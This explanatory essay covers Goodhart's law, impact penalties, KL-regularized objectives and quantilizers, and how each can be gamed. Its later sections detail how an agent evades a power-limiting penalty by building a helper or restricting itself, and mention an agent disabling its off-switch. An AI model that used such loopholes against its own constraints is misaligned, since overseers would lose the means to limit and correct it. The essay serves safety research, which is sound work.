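# Can a formal rule against over-optimization be gamed in its turn?

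## What is a rule against over-optimization, and how is it written down?

A rule against over-optimization is a formal device that designers add to an artificial agent to stop it from pushing a measurable target to extremes. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model that operates a computer. Its policy specifies which action it takes in each situation, or the probability of each action it might take. Many agents acquire their policies through reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more.

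Designers need such rules because they can rarely write down what they want, which is called the true objective, or U. It might be a useful answer, a healthy patient or a well-run factory. Since no program can measure U directly, designers give the agent a proxy, V, which is measurable and usually rises and falls with U. Exam marks, for example, are a fair proxy for learning until the pressure to score well drives students to cheat. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that regularities in monetary statistics tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Marilyn Strathern later generalized this into what is now called Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

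Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, illustrates Goodhart's law with a nail factory. The owner cares about U, the number of true nails the factory makes, but the agent in charge counts V, the number of straight pieces of metal. While the factory runs much as it always has, nearly every straight piece of metal is a nail, so U and V move together. As the agent gains power and controls more of the world's metal production, V keeps rising while U falls, because a plain rod adds as much to V as a nail does.

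It is a tautology that an agent maximizing V will raise U by less than an agent maximizing U would. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong warns against confusing this with the claim that U will at some point start to fall, which depends on what people happen to want. If the factory's owner wanted twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of true nails, the runaway agent would serve its owner very well. We are confident that the nail factory will end badly because we know that nobody wants that.

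Over-optimization means pushing a proxy so far that the true objective stops rising and falls. It is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) generated a large range of small simulated worlds (grids, trees, random networks of states), paired a true reward in each with a series of proxies at growing distances from it, and optimized each proxy harder and harder. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. Some imperfect proxies do no harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to the true score plus a constant is wrong about every option but still ranks them all correctly. Wahi also reports a case in between, where the proxy rose and the true objective stayed flat. A change to a language model's instructions raised its pass rate with an automated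 judge from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new instructions copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at finding defects did not change.

### Where to stop

A commenter under Armstrong's nail-factory post worked out a small numerical example of the rise and the fall. In the example, x and y are two good things, and U = x + 2y. The people have only lived with y at 10 and x between 1 and 4. They have never seen y change, so they do not know that it matters, and they choose V = x.

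At the start, x = 2 and y = 10, so U is 22. The agent raises x to 10 without changing y, and U rises to 30. But x and y draw on the same pool of resources, which nobody knows, and x + y can never exceed 20. Beyond x = 10, each further unit of x reduces y by one, so U falls by one. By x = 18, U is back to 22. At x = 20, y is 0 and the proxy is at its highest, but U is 20, lower than at the start.

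Suppose the designer knows Goodhart's law and also knows that U is a weighted sum, that V omits exactly one ingredient, and that the two ingredients compete for a single pool. The commenter points out that the designer still cannot tell where to stop, because that depends on the size of the pool, which cannot be determined from V.

| Largest possible x + y | x at which U peaks | U at the peak | U once the agent has pushed x to its limit |
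|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 (the starting point) | 22 | 12 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| no limit | none | none | keeps rising |

With a pool of 12, the agent does damage from its first step. With a pool of 40, even an agent that never stops leaves people far better off than they began, though ten short of the best they could have had. The weights also matter, because if x were worth 2 and y only 1, every swap of y for x would be a gain and the agent should never stop. People in the example could notice that they had become less happy and stop the agent, but noticing requires access to U, or at least to a better proxy than V, and the agent has neither.

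Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general form of the result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a robot's proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes. If the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also give the exact condition under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, the states that offer any decent level of utility must form a bounded set, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough.

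Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two cannot fall below zero, the agent ends with about 7.07 of each measured attribute and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1.

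### Object level and meta level

The natural repair is to improve V by adding y to the sum, or by counting only true nails. This is an object-level repair, meaning that it changes what the agent aims for. Such repairs often fix known faults, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that there are too many possible faults to list and exclude in advance.

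A rule against over-optimization leaves V unchanged and works at the meta level, which concerns how hard, or in what manner, the agent pursues its aim. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the idea as "optimizing less hard" and compares it to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple taken at random will almost certainly be good, even if the person choosing doesn't know which one is bad, but searching for the most extreme apple removes that protection.

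In the x + 2y example, a meta-level rule might tell the agent not to take x above 4, the highest value anyone has experience of. With a pool of 20, the agent would stop at U = 24, giving up six units of possible gain but avoiding the fall to 20. With a pool of 12, it would stop at U = 20, taking a small loss instead of falling to 12. Such rules are attractive because the designer doesn't need to know the size of the pool or even that y exists. The drawback is that with an unlimited pool, the same rule throws away almost everything the agent could have achieved.

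### Three ways to write the rule

An agent cannot follow the advice "do not push V to extremes" until somebody turns it into mathematics. The most direct method is to subtract a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent a score of the form

score = V − μR

where R measures how much the agent changes the world and μ sets how heavily that counts. In plain terms, the agent earns points for V and loses points for disturbing things. R is an impact penalty, and it needs a baseline, some picture of the undisturbed world. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the agent never came on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the switch-on signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent then compares the future in which the signal arrived with the future in which it did not, across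 millions or billions of assorted variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They also put a ceiling on V, so that no gain on the task can pay for an enormous R.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measure impact as the change in the agent's ability to pursue a collection of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that moment. They multiply the penalty by λ, which can loosely express how wrong the designer thinks the proxy might be. In most of their test worlds, the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, but doing so ends the episode, which removes its ability to pursue anything else and incurs a penalty of λ. The net reward is therefore 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, the agent never reaches the goal, and when λ is very small, it starts to cause the side effects that the penalty is meant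 to prevent.

Designers can instead hold the agent near a reference distribution, a trusted spread of behaviour such as the actions a person would take, each as often as a person would take it. In reinforcement learning the usual name for it is a base policy. Marklund and colleagues write this version as

choose P to maximize λ · E[V] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is the reference distribution, P is the agent's own distribution over possible behaviours and E[V] is the average proxy score that P brings. The last term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The agent may chase V only as far as the gain pays for the departure from trusted behaviour. Here λ stands for optimization pressure: how widely and how well the agent searches for high-scoring options.

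The distribution that solves this problem multiplies each option's probability under P₀ by e raised to the power λV, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference picks one option once in a thousand times, and that option scores 5 points more than the others, which all tie, then the agent picks it about 1% of the time at λ = 0.5, about 13% at λ = 1, and about 96% at λ = 2. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some positive λ together beat the best an agent could do in complete ignorance, however little information about U the proxy carries. The designer still has to find that λ, just as with x.

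This form of the rule is already the standard objective for training language models on human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, so β corresponds to 1/λ. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a blunter method, the quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the agent ranks the options in the reference distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q at 1%, the agent picks the freak option above one time in ten, however high its score.

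The remaining method works on the agent's beliefs. The agent's prior is the probabilities it assigns to candidates for the true objective before it sees any evidence. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already suggested that an agent should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about U, not as the definition of U. In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot for a place with grass and dirt paths and writes a reward that ignores lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives into the first lava it meets. Their robot infers that Alice would have written much the same reward whether or not she minded lava, since she did not have lava in mind, and with a cautious planner it goes around it.

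Armstrong adds the expectation of over-optimization itself to the prior. In simplified notation, the agent should

choose π to maximize E[ U(π) | U(π₀) > U(π_V) ]

where U(π) is how much of the true objective a policy π yields on average, π₀ is some default policy and π_V is the policy that maximizes V. The agent picks the policy that looks best once it has ruled out every candidate objective on which all-out pursuit of V would beat ordinary behaviour. Without that condition, and with errors in V equally likely in either direction, the errors cancel and the agent maximizes V exactly as before. The condition is a substantive claim about the world. In the x + 2y example it is true when the pool is 20, since the starting point is worth 22 and the maximizer ends at 20, and false when the pool is 40.

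Can an agent that searches hard enough satisfy such a rule in ways its designers never intended, just as it can satisfy V without achieving U? If it can, would adding more rules to guard the first ever solve the problem? Are rules about optimizing any easier to get right than the values they protect?

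## Why would such a rule itself be a proxy?

A designer who adds a rule against over-optimization has a principle in mind, something like "finish the job without doing anything drastic", but the agent gets only the formal text. A page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, gives an example of an agent that follows the text and violates the principle. The agent has a job that four buckets of water would finish. Its designers foresee that it might flood the workplace, so they forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent stays within the limit by using its 50 kilograms to build small machines, which build more machines, which flood the workplace.

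In general form, the objection runs as follows:

1. The written rule only approximates the principle that its designers intend.
2. Some options satisfy the text of the rule and break the principle.
3. Those options tend to score high on V.
4. So an agent that searches for the highest V the text allows will tend to select them.

If the argument is right, the rule is a proxy too. It stands in for the principle as V stands in for U, and it works until an agent optimizes against it.

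Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. A formal rule has to refer to things a program can compute, such as kilograms moved or the KL divergence from a reference distribution, and whether an action is "drastic" is not one of them. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* compares the problem to the word "poisonous". It is one word, but the set of molecules it covers is very complicated, and a short chemical rule would misclassify some of them.

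Whether premise 2 holds depends on the setting. It fails in Arbital's tic-tac-toe example, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight serves the same purpose. Nobody can check every close variant of a forbidden business plan or drug this way.

Premise 3 matters most, because without it the exceptions would be rare accidents. One reason to believe it is an effect that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for attributes left out of a proxy. LessWrong has an example. When Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, suggested training AI to make humans smile, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the best-scoring outcome would be a universe full of molecule-sized smiley faces. The goal rewards the number of faces but doesn't specify their size, so optimizing for it makes them as small as possible.

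For a rule against over-optimization, premise 3 is close to true by definition. Such a rule is meant to forbid the options that V ranks highest, so any option it wrongly allows comes from the top of V's ranking. The loopholes in a rule such as "don't break vases" could lie anywhere in that ranking, because the things it forbids may have little to do with V.

### A penalty is one more thing to maximize

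Writing the rule as a penalty does not get around the argument. An agent with the score V − μR maximizes a single function, call it W, exactly as it used to maximize V. Let R* be the penalty that would match the designers' principle perfectly. Then

W = (V − μR*) + μ(R* − R)

The first term is the score the designers intended. The second is positive wherever the written penalty undercounts what the agent has done. The agent gains equally from raising either term.

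Suppose that plan A is honest work with V = 10, and its true and written penalties are both 1. Plan B has V = 30 and a true penalty of 10, but it works through a channel that R does not register, so its written penalty is 0. With μ = 5, plan A scores 5. Plan B scores 30, though it would score −20 under the true penalty. Raising μ to 20 to strengthen the penalty lowers plan A's score to −10 and leaves plan B's at 30. Doing nothing, which scores 0, now beats plan A, and plan B still beats both.

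Engineers already run into the inaction half of this. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties in reinforcement learning, describes agents that stop doing anything useful when designers misapply a penalty. It advises penalizing specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, keeping the reward for results as the main driver, and giving a credit for the compliant action, with an "un-gameable" target. That advice is reasonable for destructive commands but much harder to follow for "do not push V to extremes", which names no particular action. Impact penalties also have other problems. For example, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that some of them give an agent a reason to stop other agents from making irreversible changes.

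### A million plans

How much damage a faulty rule allows depends on how hard the agent searches. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000,000 plans, and the 10,000 that score highest on V are exactly the ones that are truly extreme. The rule permits every ordinary plan and catches 99% of the extreme ones, so it lets through 100 extreme plans. For most purposes, we would call that a good filter.

An agent that picks at random among the permitted plans picks an extreme one about 0.01% of the time (100 out of 990,100). An agent that picks the permitted plan with the highest V picks an extreme one every time, because the 100 that slipped through outscore everything else. If each of the 10,000 extreme plans instead had an independent 1% chance of slipping through, the maximizing agent would be safe only if none did, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁴³.

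Most agents fall somewhere in between. One might examine N plans drawn at random from the million, discard those the rule forbids and keep the best of the rest. It ends up with an extreme plan whenever its sample contains at least one that the rule missed, which happens with probability roughly 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N.

| Plans examined | No rule (10,000 extreme plans available) | Rule passes 1% of them (100) | Rule passes 0.01% of them (1) |
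|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule does real work. An agent that has it can examine 10,000 plans at the same risk that an agent without it runs at 100, and a rule a hundred times more accurate buys another factor of 100. But a 1% error rate is neither safe nor dangerous in itself. An agent that examines 1,000 plans goes wrong about one time in ten, and the same agent with ten times the search goes wrong more often than not. A designer who tested the rule at the weaker setting would learn little about the stronger one. (A quantilizer, which limits the search directly, would pick an extreme plan about 1% of the time if it drew from the top 1% of permitted plans.)

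All of this depends on premise 3. If the 100 slipped plans were scattered at random through the ranking by V, the agent's choice would be extreme about 0.01% of the time, no matter how many plans it examined.

The example makes the rule look better than it is by keeping the list of plans fixed. Suppose the designers find and close all 100 loopholes, and then a more capable version of the agent can conceive of ten million further plans in the same proportions. Of these, 100,000 are extreme, and the rule allows 1,000 of them.

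### Nearest unblocked strategy

This idea is called the nearest unblocked strategy, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) credits it to a 2015 text by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky explains it on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. If an agent ranks X as the best thing to do and its programmers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the next-best thing may be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

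Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They ban the scheduled drugs, and it starts designing a new one. They ban all forced drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Once the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

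Made-up scores show why the help with the garbage doesn't return sooner. Suppose household help is worth 50 points, heroin 120 and cocaine 118. The penalty cuts heroin to 20, which leaves cocaine on top, far ahead of household help. If heroin had been worth 300, the AI would have chosen it despite the same 100-point penalty.

None of this requires ill will. In an earlier draft of the Arbital text, preserved in LessWrong's revision history, Yudkowsky says that the agent "is not secretly an evil genie". If its top-ranked option is blocked, it takes the next one, which resembles the first because the same features gave both their high scores. The essay *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that a banned behaviour probably scored well, since the AI was attempting it, so similar behaviours probably score well too.

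A commenter under that essay gives a real example. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships out of battle as fuel tenders, and let damaged ships swap places with them. Players rarely used this exchange, but Eurisko made warships serve as tenders, so that fresh fighting ships replaced damaged ones. Starting in 1982, the tournament's directors slowed the exchange. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. This is one anecdote from the program's author, but the rule-makers were competent and were trying to stop a trick they had already seen.

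An agent that has learned its constraint from training faces the same problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a hypothetical AI that has learned two goals, being honest and making as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can invent a wide range of money-making schemes, some of them will probably be honest by its concept but dishonest by ours.

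One reply is that the agent should not take the patch so literally. A child scolded by a grandparent for breaking a white vase does not conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, applies this to a robot that crosses a grid, losing 1 point per turn and 100 for running over a baby. Given only those numbers, it avoids the baby and crushes the vases. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. If it infers that about one unknown object in six matters, and that each of these matters a tenth as much as the baby, its best route takes nine turns and runs over two objects, for an expected loss of 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3 points. If it also notices that people keep underestimating how many objects they care about, even after correcting themselves, it raises its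 estimate to one in three and runs over only one.

This seems a better way to use a patch, and it would block many of the moves in the heroin story. But someone still has to specify how uncertain the agent should be. Wei Dai, a frequent critic in these discussions, asked Armstrong what happens if the designers mistakenly record, with certainty, that some terrible kind of computation has zero value, since the agent would then have no reason to doubt it. Armstrong's main worry was similar. He thought people might write out a method for handling unfamiliar situations and misjudge how reliable it was. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, has likewise argued that a mixture of candidate values is itself a single function to maximize.

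### Three ways the argument could fail

Yudkowsky's related page, *patch resistant*, says that a problem which defeats simple patches may still have a solution. Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny for any rule about the open world, so a solution would probably have to show that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

A designer might prove a guarantee that holds whatever errors the proxy contains. The designer would then not need to close every loophole, because the guarantee would limit the expected damage from those that remain.

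The rules might also form a hierarchy, with a second rule checking the plans that the first one passes, a third checking those that the second passes, and so on. If each rule catches 99% of the extreme plans that reach it, 10,000 such plans become 100, then 1, then an average of 0.01, and the danger soon becomes negligible. This assumes that the rules make unrelated mistakes. If the same plans fool every rule, 100 still get through however many rules there are. The hierarchy therefore has to reach a fixed point that is safe, because extra rules can stop making any difference while extreme plans are still getting through.

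The remaining possibility is an agent that does not search against the rule. In a comment on the Arbital text, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agreed that "do X but not Y" is a doomed design, and called it one more ad hoc proxy for our values. He concluded that designers should build systems that do not maximize any explicitly defined target. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement was probably over whether advanced agents will maximize something over a rich space of options, and bet that even Christiano's preferred designs would do so once someone spelled out the details.

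Telling the agent to stop at "good enough" does not settle that bet. LessWrong's page on the flooded workplace describes an agent that earns at most 1 point, for a satisfactory outcome. If it maximizes its expected score, it may still take extreme measures to make success slightly more certain. An agent that accepts any plan with a high enough expected score has no reason to do this, but it would accept either the four buckets or the flood. If some component that proposes plans is minimizing its use of disk space, and the flood happens to take fewer bytes to describe, the agent will flood the workplace.

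## How can an agent obey a limit on its impact and still gain power?

If an impact penalty is itself a proxy, a capable agent should be able to find important changes that add nothing to the measured distance from the baseline. Turner and colleagues designed one such penalty, attainable utility preservation, to discourage agents from gaining power. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong described how an agent could get around it by building another agent to do the work.

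### Baselines and distances

An impact penalty needs a baseline to measure change against. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, such as a colleague moving a chair, and has a reason to prevent them. The inaction baseline, the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted, removes that problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back to avoid the penalty, since the vase would have smashed if the agent had never acted.

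The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing on its latest turn, with its earlier actions unchanged. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses this baseline so that the agent is not penalized repeatedly for one action and is never penalized for doing nothing. Armstrong's agent exploits the lack of a penalty for doing nothing.

The designer also has to choose how to measure distance from the baseline. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes the agent for every state of the world that has become harder for it to reach than it would be from the baseline. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

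Attainable utility preservation replaces states with auxiliary goals, which need not be anything people care about. The score for an action a is

score(a) = V(a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

where Qᵢ(a) is the best the agent could do at goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the best it could do after a turn of doing nothing. Suppose a warehouse robot has three auxiliary goals, and after doing nothing it could score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on them, a total of 1. Moving a crate earns 0.3 and drains a little battery, which lowers one of the three by 0.05. Stealing the master keys earns 1 but raises each of the three by 0.3. With λ at 1, the crate scores 0.25 and the keys score 0.1, so the robot moves the crate. The formula counts changes in either direction, so wrecking the warehouse would also be expensive.

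Turner distinguishes this formula from the informal idea behind it, roughly "do the task, but don't gain power". The idea rests on a conjecture that agents with the wrong goals cause catastrophes mainly because power helps them reach those goals. If that is right, an agent with no reason to gain power has little reason to cause a catastrophe, and the designer doesn't have to know what people value. In Turner's example, a paperclip-making agent that followed the idea would make its production line a bit more efficient but would not build lots of factories or copy itself. Turner thought the idea solved the problem of defining impact, but that no formula fully captured it.

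### The helper robot

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how wide the gap can be with an example set in a small world of squares. The agent earns 1 point the first time any robot steps on a blue button. A red button earns the agent nothing, but the designers use it to measure power, so the one auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto that button as soon as possible.

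The agent starts eight moves from the red button. If each turn of delay reduces a reward's value by 10% (Armstrong leaves the rate open), the agent's measured power is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. One step towards the red button would raise it to 0.48, and the agent would be penalized for the increase.

Next to the agent lie three parts that fit together into another robot, which we can call the helper. It can do everything the agent can. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent proceeds as follows:

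1. It assembles the helper in a neighbouring square but leaves off the legs. The quickest way to get a robot onto the red button is still for the agent to walk there, so its measured power is still 0.43. The penalty is zero.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns, and after that to do whatever the agent wants done. The quickest way to the red button has not changed, so the penalty is zero.
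3. It attaches the legs and switches the helper on. Without the pause, a helper one square nearer the red button might get there first, which would raise the agent's measured power. With a two-turn head start the agent would still arrive first, so the penalty is zero again.
4. It does nothing for the rest of time. The actual world and the baseline are now the same world, because the baseline is whatever would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.

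After two turns there are no limits on the helper at all. The agent has kept to the formula at every step.

Armstrong's earlier post *Appendix* gives the helper a way to gain power. The agent lives in a very long corridor with glowing squares in alcoves along one side. A robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which makes it very powerful in this world. The agent can reach the red button only by teleporting, so its measured power depends on how close it is to a glowing square. It starts two moves away, so it needs two moves and a teleport to reach the button, and its power is 0.9³, or 0.73. A step closer would raise that to 0.81 and a step back would lower it to 0.66, and the agent would be penalized for either.

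If the penalty is heavy enough, the agent zigzags down the corridor, staying two moves from the nearest glowing square, and reaches the blue button without ever learning to teleport. The penalty has worked as its designers intended. But if the parts of a helper are nearby, the agent builds one and then stands still while the helper walks to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. This is the better plan whenever walking would take at least three turns longer than building.

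Preventing the agent from standing still wouldn't help much. The helper could take the agent apart after committing to teleport it to the red button if it ever asked. The agent never asks, but because it could, its measured power stays the same.

### Looking further ahead

The formula covers only the next turn, so it misses slow effects. For example, an agent could put a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it five turns later. Krakovna and colleagues had already addressed this with inaction rollouts. For every k, these compare the future in which the agent acts and then does nothing for k turns with the future in which it does nothing for k + 1 turns.

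A designer could instead roll both futures forward under some other policy, but Armstrong shows that this leaves the helper completely free. The agent programs the helper to protect the agent's access to the red button as long as the agent follows that policy, and to act without restriction once the agent departs from it. The penalty depends on imagined futures in which the agent follows the policy, so the helper protects the agent's access in all of them. In the real world the agent does nothing, which departs from the policy, so the helper is unrestricted.

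When the rollout policy is to do nothing, this trick fails, because the helper cannot tell the real world from the imagined one. Armstrong argues that the stepwise baseline then works like a plain inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the helper. So we need to know how much a helper can do without being penalized under that baseline.

### Gaining power and losing it

In Armstrong's small world nothing happens unless the agent acts, so under the inaction baseline the agent's power is always compared with 0.43. If the designers penalize only power above that level, the penalty applies whenever the agent is fewer than eight moves from the red button. The agent can reach the blue button by a short corridor that passes right beside the red one, or by a winding corridor that stays away from it and takes 28 turns. With a heavy penalty it takes the winding corridor, and the point it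 earns at the end is worth only 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05.

A helper can take the short corridor, a nine-turn walk. The helper passes within one move of the red button, but the penalty depends only on what the agent could do, and the agent is still at the start, eight moves from the button. If the helper takes five turns to build, the point arrives after 14 turns and is worth about 0.23, more than four times what it would be worth without the helper. Building the helper is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

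To keep its measured power low, the agent has to give up easy control of the helper. If the helper obeyed a shout of "go south", the agent could get the red button pressed in one turn, and its measured power would jump to 0.9. So the agent sets the helper's program early, before the helper is complete, and makes it hard to change.

Armstrong argues that designers could not add the helper's power to the agent's without a general way to recognize helpers, which need not have anything like a mind. A helper could be a boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask how well a boulder could do if it decided to go for the red button instead. One commenter pointed out that the formula also can't distinguish a helper from a person.

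This baseline still restricts the helper. If the short corridor ran across the red button, the helper could not use it, because the agent could then get the button pressed by waiting, and the agent's measured power would rise towards 1 as the helper approached. Armstrong describes the change as a shift from a rule against being able to do something to a rule against doing it. In the discussion under *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, Armstrong adds that the helper in the corridor world is not allowed to press the red button but is allowed to learn to teleport.

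Penalties for losing power are harder to game. Armstrong changes the example by placing the red button 15 moves away, penalizing the agent only for falling below the baseline, and removing the helper's legs, so that the agent has to donate its own. Without legs, the agent can't walk to the button, so its measured power drops from 0.21 to zero and it is penalized for the full difference. It can avoid the penalty if the helper obeys orders, since it can then send the helper to press the button. But in that case the two robots together still have the option that the penalty is meant to protect.

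Attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses of power, so to gain power without a penalty, the agent needs a helper that keeps its measured power exactly constant. Armstrong compares this to a person who must hold very little cash but always be able to get more, and who therefore spends the cash and keeps a bank card.

| Penalty | What it charges for | Can a helper escape it under the stepwise inaction baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
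|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of billions of variables | Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Losing options | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Gaining or losing power | Yes | Mostly: it can gain power but not lose it |

These are Armstrong's verdicts. The "mostly" is partly a judgement, because a helper has to satisfy more constraints as the designers add auxiliary goals, and nobody has proved that it always can. Armstrong expects that it can because a human found these programs by hand and a powerful agent would have many more options. The agent also doesn't need a penalty of zero, only a lower one than it would incur by doing the job itself. If he is right, a rule meant to keep agents from becoming powerful is easier for powerful agents to evade.

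### Escape by self-restriction

The helper is one example of a more general problem that Armstrong identifies. When a penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can escape it by restricting its own future actions. In the small world, an agent that could lock its own steering, so that it couldn't turn while walking, could go straight down the short corridor itself. It would pass right beside the red button but be unable to turn towards it, so its measured power would never rise.

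At the extreme, Armstrong imagines the original agent sealed in a box inside its own helper. The helper has promised to obey the agent's orders in certain circumstances that will never arise, and the agent never gives any. The helper is really the same agent with fewer restrictions. (Designs that merely make an agent search less hard face a related difficulty, since a mild agent may still build a maximizer.)

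Turner largely agreed with the diagnosis and wondered whether some design would give the agent no reason to restrict itself. A commenter on *Appendix* called the mismatch between measured and actual power the main open challenge in impact measurement.

This is a clear example of the general argument's second premise. Whether the agent could press the red button is a reasonable proxy for whether it is powerful, as long as it acts through its own body and keeps its options open. Ordinary agents do both, so the formula would pass any test in which nobody had thought of building a helper.

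### Can the penalty charge for the helper?

The main reply to Armstrong came from a commenter under *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, who argued that inaction rollouts already penalize the agent for much of what a helper does. If the helper ever achieves one of the auxiliary goals, this shows up in the imagined future where the agent builds it and then does nothing, and the agent is penalized. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty only with helpers that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, and designers can choose goals that make this difficult. One such goal would be to reach any state of the world except the one just before the agent built the helper. Building a helper would achieve this goal by taking the world out of that state at least once, whereas waiting would leave the world there.

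In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong objected that the proposal requires designers to define a subagent (an agent that another agent creates), which Armstrong suspected was impossible. Armstrong also objected that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for the alternatives, not just greater than zero.

The commenter answered the first objection well by pointing out that the designers only have to recognize the starting state and don't need to know which later states contain subagents.

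The second objection is harder to answer. Suppose a job is worth 2 points, and doing it directly takes 100 steps with a distance of 0.01 each, for a total of 1. Building a helper has a distance of 0.3, and the agent then does nothing, which adds no distance.

| Weight on the penalty | Do the job directly | Build a helper | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 0 |
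| 3 | −1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 7 | −5 | −0.1 | 0 |

No positive weight makes the agent do the job itself. As the designers raise the weight, the agent switches directly from building a helper to doing nothing. It would do the job itself only if the penalty for building the helper exceeded the total penalty for doing the job directly, which here means a distance above 1.

How realistic these numbers are depends on how often the penalty applies to ordinary work. The commenter conceded that rollouts have a general flaw here that needed fixing. A driver on a winding road has to keep turning the wheel, and each turn looks like a large impact compared with letting go and crashing. Under a stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized at every bend, while an agent that hands over to a helper is penalized only once. Fixing this would remove one of the agent's reasons to build a helper, but the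 helper could still gain powers that the auxiliary goals don't measure, as Armstrong pointed out.

### Later repairs

Soon after Armstrong's posts, Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and measuring how much better the agent becomes at its own goal. An agent can get better at making paperclips while fooling a measure of its power to press a red button, but a direct measure of its ability to make paperclips would capture that gain. Turner also changed the formula to penalize only gains and to ignore the agent's immediate reward. In a test world where the agent can disable its off-switch to finish a level, the original formula let it do so whenever λ was 1 or less, and the new one only when λ was 0.125 or less.

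This closed some loopholes but not the central one in Armstrong's argument, because doing nothing still carried no penalty. The agent can also avoid a penalty while it builds the helper. It programs the helper so that, if finished on time, it will hold the agent back for one turn before starting work, and if finished a turn late, it will start at once. The helper starts work on the same turn in either case, so building and pausing leave the agent with identical prospects and the formula gives no penalty. Turner conceded that the problem had survived every other improvement, and that this was evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder than the rest.

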